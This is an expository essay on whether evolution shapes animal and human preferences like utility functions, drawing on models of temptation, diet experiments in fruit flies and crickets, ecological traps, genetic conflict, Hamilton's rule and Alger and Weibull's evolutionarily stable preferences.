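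The best *y* makes the agent indifferent to eating exactly when eating makes no difference on average. Suppose that when the agent estimates the benefit of eating at *t*, the true average benefit is 0.1 + 0.5*t*. The true benefit is zero when *t* is −0.2, so the best *y* is 0.2. Without *y*, the agent would refuse meals it estimated to be slightly harmful (*t* between −0.2 and 0), although such meals help on average.

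A liking therefore need not correct the agent's average error. If its estimates average 0.4, the true benefits average 0.3, so it overestimates the value of eating on average. It should still get extra pleasure from food, because only its errors in close decisions matter. If its estimates carried less information, so that the true average was 0.1 + 0.1*t*, the best *y* would rise to 1, enough to make it eat whatever it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, since we are unlikely ever to have good evidence that not blinking is a good idea.

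The same reasoning may explain temptation. People probably judge the dangers of a hunting trip better than they judge whether they can safely skip a meal, since a famine may follow many good years. Suppose, then, that the best utility for eating steak is 0.1 when the steak is still to be hunted and 0.3 when it is on the grill. If the utility must be the same in both cases, selection can set it at 0.1 and make leaving a visible steak uneaten unpleasant, with a utility of −0.2, so that eating the steak on the grill is still 0.3 better than leaving it.

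Someone with this utility function is happiest with no cashews on the table, less happy eating them, and unhappiest looking at them without eating any, so they may put the cashews away before dinner. A utility function that ranks only foods can't explain this, because removing an option never helps a person who would simply choose the best one. A function that also includes what the person can see does explain it. Samuelson and Swinkels rely mostly on everyday examples here. They also show that temptation need not be strongest where people's information is poorest, so failing to find that pattern would not refute the theory.

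Selection may even favour false expectations. Surveys have found that people expect to be happier in California, although Californians are no happier than others. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) applies the idea of a movable scale of value to pleasure. Because the brain is noisy and can produce only a limited range of pleasure, that range should cover the outcomes a person is likely to face, and shift when their circumstances change.

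Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 100. After a good first year, second-year outcomes lie between 60 and 100, and after a bad one between 0 and 40. If pleasure always runs from 0 at the bottom of the likely range to 1 at the top, an outcome of 80 after a good year feels the same as 20 after a bad one. A person who foresaw this would have no reason to work for a good first year. To make the right choice, they must expect a difference in happiness that they won't feel. The numbers a person uses to make a decision can therefore differ from the satisfaction they feel afterward, even if selection for offspring produced both.

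### Responses without a goal

In all these models, the individual maximises something. The anthropologist Donald Symons and the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides think instead that organisms carry out responses that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those responses help now. On their view, organisms maximise neither fitness nor any general substitute for it.

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen uses this view to criticise Robson. Robson compares flexible individuals that have utility functions with automata whose genes fix their choices. Vromen objects that this comparison leaves out a likelier alternative, a collection of specialised mechanisms that each respond to particular circumstances. People often fail a certain logic test, for example, but do much better when the same problem is about catching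 someone who has broken a social agreement. Cosmides and Tooby take this as evidence of a mechanism for detecting cheats. Such mechanisms together can produce flexible behaviour because different ones become active as circumstances change.

The spider *Portia* gets around obstacles by following horizontal lines in its view. This simple rule helps it take detours that first lead away from its prey, and keep going when the prey is out of sight. It presumably has to remember roughly where the prey was, but it doesn't need to calculate the value of each route.

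Vromen also doubts that Robson's bandit rule is as simple as it looks, because an animal would have to keep a running total while attending to everything else. A less demanding rule is to stay with an option after a satisfying result and switch after a disappointing one. In our example, an animal that stayed after 2 units of food and switched after 1 would spend two-thirds of its time on the better option and never settle on it. So a suitable utility function isn't enough for success without memory. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained the advantage of intelligence rather than the origin of utility, which both rules presuppose.

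That account of the origin of utility seems right, but the simpler rule still needs a standard for what counts as satisfying. An animal with no inherited liking for food couldn't apply either rule.

Robson and Vromen also disagree about the biological resources each design would need. In a later paper, Robson argued that storing a utility for each option takes fewer resources than storing the better option in every pair. Ten foods need 10 utilities or 45 pairs, and a hundred foods need 100 utilities or 4,950 pairs. Vromen asks why inborn choices should work by pairs, since a single instruction to eat whatever tastes sweet could cover dozens of foods. Vromen also argues that Robson's comparison mixes up the resources needed to encode a capacity in the genes, to grow the brain tissue for it, and to use it. Until someone measures these resources, we can't tell from this argument which design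 selection would favour.

Both sides expect old preferences or responses to persist in new surroundings, so maladaptive behaviour alone can't show which side is right. A more useful test is whether an animal makes trade-offs. Samuelson and Swinkels describe moths as having a utility for flying toward the light. If a moth would accept a dimmer light for enough nectar, and would accept less nectar when it was hungrier, describing it as having a utility would be helpful. If it flew at the lamp regardless of what else was available, the rule "fly toward the light" would predict its behaviour just as well as a utility function.

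### When preferences pay for themselves

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, offers conditions under which each side could be right. A preference here is a state of the nervous system that represents how much an action is worth. Building and using such states takes energy and time. Spurrett argues that selection will favour them when:

- parts of the body have several possible uses, as legs do but a car's air bag does not;
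- simple cues don't reliably show the animal what to do;
- the benefits of better choices exceed the costs of the extra machinery;
- small changes to the existing nervous system can produce that machinery.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that most animals could manage with a fixed order of drives, because signals inside the body are reliable. Spurrett replies that even body temperature is hard to sense. Cold receptors outnumber warmth receptors by about eight to one on the human nose and about four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The nervous system has to combine these signals before a person can tell whether to seek warmth.

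A fixed order of needs also wastes opportunities. An animal that always put thirst before hunger would walk past fifty seeds for one more sip of water. To avoid this, it needs a common measure for comparing its options. Spurrett argues that this measure can't be a physical quantity such as calories, because the animal is sometimes short of energy and at other times short of water or daylight.

Sometimes a fixed order of priority is good enough. The sea slug whose egg-laying hormone stops it from eating its own eggs loses little by never comparing the value of eating with that of laying. An animal that has just seen a hawk may do better to flee at once than to work out the value of its half-eaten meal. Spurrett expects real animals to combine both methods, perhaps with detailed preferences among foods but a simple threshold for switching from feeding to flight. A utility function would then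 describe how the animal chooses food well, but would be a poor description of when it flees.

### What flies and crickets choose to eat

Diet is useful for testing how closely an animal's preferences follow its fitness, because experimenters can measure both what the animal chooses to eat and how each diet affects it. Lee, Simpson and colleagues (2008), in *Lifespan and reproduction in Drosophila*, gave each of 1,008 female fruit flies one of 28 liquid diets, covering seven protein-to-carbohydrate ratios at four concentrations. They recorded how much each fly ate, how many eggs she laid and how long she lived.

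The flies lived longest on 1 part protein to 16 parts carbohydrate, and laid eggs fastest on a ratio of 1 to 2. They laid the most eggs over their lifetimes on a ratio of 1 to 4, because they laid fairly quickly and still lived fairly long. When Lee and colleagues let flies mix their own diet, the flies ate close to this ratio. A fly that valued only survival would have eaten much less protein, and one that valued only her current rate of laying would have eaten more.

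This is an unusually close match between a preference and a measure of reproduction, but a taste for a certain mixture of foods is enough to produce it, so the fly doesn't have to value eggs. The experiment also measured eggs rather than surviving offspring, and it used one laboratory strain whose females had mated only once. *Diet has independent effects on the pace and shape of aging* notes that running out of sperm might have affected their laying, but that an experiment with repeatedly mated flies gave almost identical results. The review *Macronutrient balance and lifespan* compares fruit flies, field crickets and Queensland fruit flies. Females of all three reproduce most on a diet with more protein than the one on which they live longest.

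The agreement is less impressive when we include males. Jensen, McClure and colleagues (2015), in *Sex-specific effects of protein and carbohydrate intake on reproduction but not lifespan*, found that male fruit flies produced offspring fastest on the same diet that gave them the longest lives, whereas females laid eggs fastest on a different diet. *Mapping sex differences in the effects of protein and carbohydrates on lifespan* puts the best ratio of protein to carbohydrate for long life at almost exactly 1 to 16 in both sexes. A male with the females' preference for protein would therefore eat more of it than is best for either his lifespan or his reproduction.

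According to *Testing the Effects of dl-Alpha-Tocopherol Supplementation on Oxidative Damage, Total Antioxidant Protection*, female field crickets also live longest on one diet, with a protein-to-carbohydrate ratio of 1 to 3, and lay the most eggs on another, with a ratio of 1 to 1. Males, which attract females by calling, can live long and call a lot on much the same diet.

If males and females each preferred the diet that suited them best, they should choose different diets. Rapkin, Archer and colleagues (2017), in *Little evidence for intralocus sexual conflict over the optimal intake of nutrients*, point out that the sexes regulate their intake in the same way. One possible reason is that both sexes inherit the same genes for appetite, so selection on one sex pulls the other away from its best diet. Rapkin and colleagues looked for this conflict in black field crickets and found little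 evidence of it. So we don't know why the sexes share a diet, but that they do is evidence against assuming that an animal prefers what is best for it.

### Roads that look like water

The diets in these experiments resembled foods that flies and crickets have eaten for a long time. Animals' preferences can serve them much less well when their surroundings change. Biologists call a place an ecological trap if animals like it at least as much as the alternatives but survive or reproduce less well there.

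Mayflies must lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarised light its surface reflects. Dry asphalt can reflect even more strongly polarised light. In 1998, György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that mayflies swarmed over roads near streams and laid eggs on them, where the eggs die. Shiny black plastic sheets also attracted mayflies. A utility function that values polarised light, rather than surviving young, predicts where mayflies lay their eggs, even though their preference for this light evolved because it helped their young survive.

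Human fertility may be a similar case. During the demographic transition, incomes rose and people had fewer children. Rayo and Robson treat this as striking evidence that people give up offspring for other things. In their formula, a person will accept fewer expected offspring in return for enough food or comfort. That did no harm while the value people put on food reflected how much it had helped their ancestors raise children. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that under modern conditions, especially with contraception, the value people put on food may no longer reflect this.

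As incomes changed, child deaths also fell and schooling became longer. Small families might also increase fitness in the long run, if children with more money and education leave more descendants. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. In this population, descendants of smaller families did better at school and earned more, but they did not have more children.

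In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny suggests that we may need different models for different periods of human history. Human behavioural ecologists treat people as maximising fitness, and economists treat them as maximising utility. Sterelny thinks the ecologists' approach fits small groups of foragers better and the economists' approach fits the large societies of the last 10,000 years better. Foragers plan for hours or days, farmers for months, and people with pensions for decades. Sterelny also warns against explaining a custom by adding a preference for it to people's utility functions. A "preference for small families" would fit falling fertility perfectly, but we would still have to explain where the preference came from.

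### Wanting what no longer helps

Knowing what increases an animal's fitness therefore doesn't tell us what it wants. To get from one to the other, we also need to know:

- **Which cues it uses.** An animal can value only what it can detect. Two species may both benefit from laying eggs in water, but if one finds water by polarised light and the other by humidity, only one of them will lay on a road.
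- **How long its surroundings have stayed the same.** Many mayflies breed once a year, so they have had only about a hundred generations since paved roads became common.
- **What information costs.** Suppose checking a second patch would raise a bird's expected meal from 10 units to 11 but use up 2 units of energy. The bird should take the first patch, and an observer who ignored the cost would often see it "prefer" the smaller meal.
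- **Which goals it has kept after they stopped being useful.** A pet cat that gets all its food from a bowl may still spend hours stalking birds.

A neutered cat still prefers fish to dry biscuits, and a warm windowsill to the garden in the rain. A utility function based on its own offspring would give all these options the same value, because the cat will never have kittens whatever it does.

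## Whose fitness? Relatives, selfish genes and parasites

An animal that can breed may still have traits that do nothing for its own reproduction, because they benefit some of its genes at the expense of the rest, or benefit a parasite. If so, it isn't clear whose fitness its utility function should measure. Okasha's condition of unity of purpose is meant to identify when it should be the organism's own. The organism's goals must be consistent with each other, and its behaviour must further them. This requires that whatever spreads copies of one of its genes also spreads copies of the others. We need this condition to say that a whole stag is trying to achieve something, but not to explain a single trait such as its antlers.

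### A fly, an ant and a mouse

Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* have an X chromosome with genes that destroy any sperm carrying a Y chromosome, so all their offspring are daughters. Suppose an ordinary male fathers 50 sons and 50 daughters, while a male with this X has less sperm and fathers 80 daughters. A father's X goes only to his daughters, so he passes on 80 copies of it instead of 50. Most of his other genes each go to half of all his offspring, so he passes on 40 copies of each instead of 50. Attracting a mate is good for all of these genes, but a utility function that counted copies of the X would favour destroying the sperm, while one that counted copies of the other genes would favour keeping it.

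In Okasha's second case, a liver fluke that must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle makes an ant climb a blade of grass and clamp its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Okasha says the ant climbs every evening, but *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature* found that infected ants bite when it is cool, whatever the time of day. An observer could fit a consistent utility function to an infected ant by supposing that it prefers grass tips in cool weather. This might predict the ant's behaviour very well, but the preference helps the fluke reproduce and probably kills the ant. So an animal can behave consistently without having unity of purpose.

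The fly and the ant each have traits that serve incompatible goals. In Okasha's third case, which is hypothetical, an animal's action defeats the animal's own goal. A gene makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that don't carry it. If she has eight pups, four with the gene and four without, she normally has enough milk for two of each kind to survive. If she kills the four without the gene, three of the others survive. She raises three young instead of four, but the number carrying the gene rises from two to three, so the gene can spread. We can explain the killing by its effect on the gene, but not by saying that the mouse wants surviving offspring.

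Real genes called maternal-effect killers come close to this. Schenkel, Patten and Ågren show in *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements* that such genes can do the animal less harm, or even none, in some conditions, including when the parent makes up for lost young. The better the surviving pups do after their siblings die, the less the gene harms the mouse.

### Genes from the mother and genes from the father

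*The meaning of intragenomic conflict* (Gardner and Ubeda, 2017) classifies conflicts within a genome by whether genes' interests differ because of where they came from, where they are going or where they are now. The fly's X chromosome has different interests because of where it is going. Genomic imprinting, in which a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from, can create conflict because of where genes came from. Imprinting affects a few hundred genes in mammals and seed plants, according to *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022).

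The biologist David Haig explains imprinting by differences in relatedness. Suppose that taking extra nutrients from its mother would raise a fetus's expected number of offspring by 0.2, but lower the total for its mother's later young, who will have other fathers, by 0.6. Each of those young has a one-half chance of carrying any gene the fetus got from its mother, so such a gene gains 0.2 but loses 0.3. A gene from the father loses nothing, because the later young aren't his. Selection therefore favours taking the nutrients if the gene responsible is active only when it comes from the father, and leaving them if it is active only when it comes from the mother. Ågren and Patten report that the evidence mostly fits Haig's theory.

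Haig and the biologist Robert Trivers have suggested that imprinting also divides the mind. Okasha quotes Trivers as saying that "we literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Okasha finds this interesting but speculative, and takes no position on it. Even if imprinted genes have opposite effects on the brain, the result might be a compromise. A fetus with both kinds of gene still takes a definite amount of food, and an adult might likewise have one stable set of preferences that isn't ideal for either set of genes. Feeling torn isn't good evidence of genetic conflict, since Samuelson and Swinkels could explain the temptation of a steak on the grill without it.

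### How much conflict is left

Genetic conflict is common, but most of the genome usually benefits from suppressing it. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority can overrule a few selfish members. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this idea with mathematical models and simulations of genes that spread by pushing a trait away from the value that is best for the individual.

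In their basic model, a gene that suppresses such a distorter spreads if suppression lowers the individual's fitness less than the distortion does. If suppression lowers fitness by 1 per cent, a distorter that lowers it by 0.5 per cent can persist, but it does little harm. A stronger version might spread faster and replace it, but if that version lowers fitness by 5 per cent, the suppressor will spread too. Selection for stronger distorters therefore tends to lead to their suppression.

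This assumes that a suitable suppressor arises soon enough. Scott and West also modelled distorters and suppressors that keep appearing by mutation. They estimate that about 4 per cent of the genome in human females would gain from a bias towards daughters. If distorters and suppressors appear at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is then about 4/96, or 4 per cent, of what an unsuppressed distorter would cause. Biologists have found real suppressors in most species known to have an X chromosome like the fly's, and crosses between fruit fly species sometimes reveal distorters that suppression had hidden.

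Okasha's own fly is an exception. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, report that its driving X makes up about 30 per cent of X chromosomes in some populations near the border between the United States and Mexico. Its frequency has been stable for at least 80 years, and large studies have found no suppressor. In a related species, suppressors spread only a few years after a different driving X did. Price and colleagues suggest that the older chromosome may have become too complicated to suppress, because it holds more than 2,100 genes in regions that rarely exchange material with other X chromosomes. Something else must stop it from taking over. Price, Bretman and colleagues (2014), in *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?*, propose that it does badly when females mate with several males, because its carriers' sperm must then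 compete with other males' sperm.

Wilson objects that hardly any organism has unity of purpose if a single selfish gene is enough to destroy it. If unity comes in degrees, it is less clear when we have to stop treating the organism as the agent. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of cells that release energy) stop the plant from making pollen. These genes pass to the next generation through seeds, so they lose nothing when the plant makes no pollen. Okasha treats this male sterility as a goal of the genes, not of the plant, but Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates it.

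I think we can answer most of this objection by applying the condition to one kind of choice at a time. Nearly all of a vole's genes benefit when it picks a burrow where it will survive the winter, so its own fitness is a reasonable guide to how selection has shaped that choice. Its own fitness is a worse guide to the proportion of sons among its young or how much food a fetus takes from its mother.

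Cells can also be in conflict, as when a cancer grows at the body's expense. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) describe two features of development that limit this in *Multicellularity in animals*. Many animals grow from a single cell, so their cells are clones, and many set aside the cells that will make eggs and sperm, so a selfish cell elsewhere in the body can't leave descendants in the next generation. But many animals have neither feature. Where the cells are clones, a liver cell that never reproduces still helps pass on its genes, because the eggs or sperm come from cells with the same genes.

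### Helping a sibling

Selection can favour helping a relative for the same reason, even though relatives share fewer genes than clones. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton published what became known as Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping when

$$rb>c.$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene as the helper. It is normally 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

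Suppose two siblings will have 1 offspring each if neither helps the other. A sibling that helps has 1 fewer offspring, and the other has 3 more. If both help, they have 3 each. If only one helps, it has none and the other has 4. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, because each has more offspring by not helping, whatever the other does. But selection favours helping, because siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, and 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. If a gene for helping is rare, a carrier's sibling also has it half the time, so carriers average 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5 offspring, compared with 1 for nearly everyone else. Cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, and 1/8 × 3 is less than 1, so selection favours not helping.

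Inclusive fitness turns this into a number for each individual. It is the number of offspring an animal would have without help from others, plus the change the animal causes in the number of offspring others have, weighted by relatedness. If an animal has no offspring but helps its sibling have three more, its score is 0 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. If it has one offspring and doesn't help, its score is 1. Any offspring an animal has because its sibling helped are left out of its own score, because they count towards the sibling's.

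In this example, we can treat the animal as if it maximised its inclusive fitness, because *b* and *c* are the same whatever its sibling does. But suppose we use the Prisoner's Dilemma from the discussion of fitness gradients, where an animal that exploits a helper has 5 offspring instead of 4. If the animal helps a sibling that doesn't help in return, it still has 1 fewer offspring, but the sibling now has 4 more. Half of 4 is more than 1, so helping is better. If the sibling does help, the animal has 2 fewer offspring by helping and the sibling has 3 more. Half of 3 is less than 2, so not helping is better. The better choice therefore depends on what the sibling does.

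If animals can help with any probability, evolution in this game stops when siblings help two-thirds of the time. Helping then loses the helper 1.67 offspring on average and gains its sibling 3.33, so the two sides of Hamilton's rule are equal. We can still calculate each action's effect on inclusive fitness at that point, but only because we already know how the siblings behave. In other games, an animal can maximise the weighted total given its partner's behaviour and still lose out to a different type.

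### What if the other did the same?

Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews models in which individuals inherit preferences instead of fixed actions. They choose what they prefer, and the choices determine how many offspring they have. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, individuals with any rare alternative have fewer offspring on average. Alger and the economist Jörgen Weibull found that selection favours a preference of the form

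$$u(x,y)=(1-\kappa)\,w(x,y)+\kappa\,w(x,x).$$

The individual chooses *x*, its partner chooses *y*, and *w*(*x*, *y*) is the individual's own number of offspring. The second term uses the number of offspring it would have if its partner also chose *x*. Alger and Weibull call κ, which lies between 0 and 1, the degree of morality, because asking what would happen if others did the same resembles Kant's ethics.

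The stable value of κ is the chance that an individual with a rare new preference has a partner who shares it. This chance equals *r* in the model, so it is 1/2 for siblings and 0 for strangers who meet at random. Economists call matching assortative when partners share preferences more often than chance would predict.

The table applies this to the siblings' first game, where an animal that doesn't help but whose sibling does has 4 offspring.

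| What the sibling does | Help, κ = 0 | Don't help, κ = 0 | Help, κ = 1/2 | Don't help, κ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't help | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With κ = 0, the numbers are counts of the animal's own offspring, so it never helps, whereas with κ = 1/2 it always helps. The 2.5, for example, is half of the 4 offspring it would have by exploiting its sibling plus half of the 1 it would have if neither helped.

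Now suppose everyone has κ = 1/2 and a few individuals appear who care only about their own offspring. Half the time their sibling is also selfish, and each has 1 offspring. Otherwise they exploit a helper and have 4. They average 2.5, while nearly everyone else has 3, so the selfish preference can't spread. Yet any helper could have 4 offspring by refusing to help. The helpers' utility function differs from their own reproductive payoff even though their genes aren't in conflict, their surroundings haven't changed and they make no mistakes.

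This preference differs from altruism. An altruist cares how many offspring its partner actually has, whereas an individual with Alger's preference cares how many it would have if its partner acted as it does. In many games, a population of altruists who give their partner's offspring a weight of *r* behaves the same way as one with Alger's preference, but Alger uses a stag hunt to show an exception. Suppose two siblings can each hunt hare or stag. Hunting hare always gives a sibling 1 offspring. Hunting stag gives each of them 3 if they do it together, but none to one who does it alone.

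If both hunt hare, an altruistic sibling has no reason to switch, because hunting stag alone would reduce its weighted total from 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5 to 0.5. But for a sibling with κ = 1/2, hare is worth 1 and stag is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, so it hunts stag. A rare type that always hunts stag also averages 1.5 offspring, because half its siblings do the same. It can therefore invade a population of altruists who all hunt hare and average 1. So maximising offspring weighted by relatedness doesn't always make a population stable.

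### Who knows what the other wants?

Alger and Weibull's result assumes that individuals can't observe their partner's preferences, though they can respond to how common each preference is. It also assumes a large population, a continuous range of choices, and preferences without sudden jumps. It doesn't rule out other preferences that lead to the same choices. The result concerns whether a preference can resist rivals once it is common, and it doesn't explain how the preference became common.

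When individuals can observe each other's preferences, even unrelated individuals may do better by caring about something other than their own offspring. In Alger's example, two people fish in the same lake, and the harder one fishes, the less the other gains from extra effort. If both care only about their own fitness, each makes an effort of 4 and has a fitness of 16. If one of them is spiteful and subtracts half the other's fitness from their own when comparing options, the spiteful person fishes harder, with an effort of 4.52. The other observes this preference and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful person then has a fitness of 16.02 and the other has 14.98, so spite can spread while it is rare.

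Two people this spiteful each have a fitness of only 14.8 when they meet, so selection doesn't favour unlimited spite. If preferences can differ only in the weight they give to the other person's fitness, the stable weight in this example is −0.2. Everyone then has a fitness of about 15.6, which is less than if they all cared only about themselves. The fisher's preference increases the fisher's fitness because the other person can see it and responds. If preferences were hidden, a preference for one's own fitness would be stable among unrelated people.

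Siblings are the clearest reason for κ to be above zero, but they also watch each other for years, so the assumption that preferences are hidden may not hold for them. Alger reports that when relatives can observe each other's preferences, the stable weight on a relative's fitness is higher than *r* if more effort by one makes effort more worthwhile for the other, and lower than *r* if it makes it less worthwhile. Alger suggests that families who hunted whales together may therefore have evolved to be more generous to each other than families who farmed.
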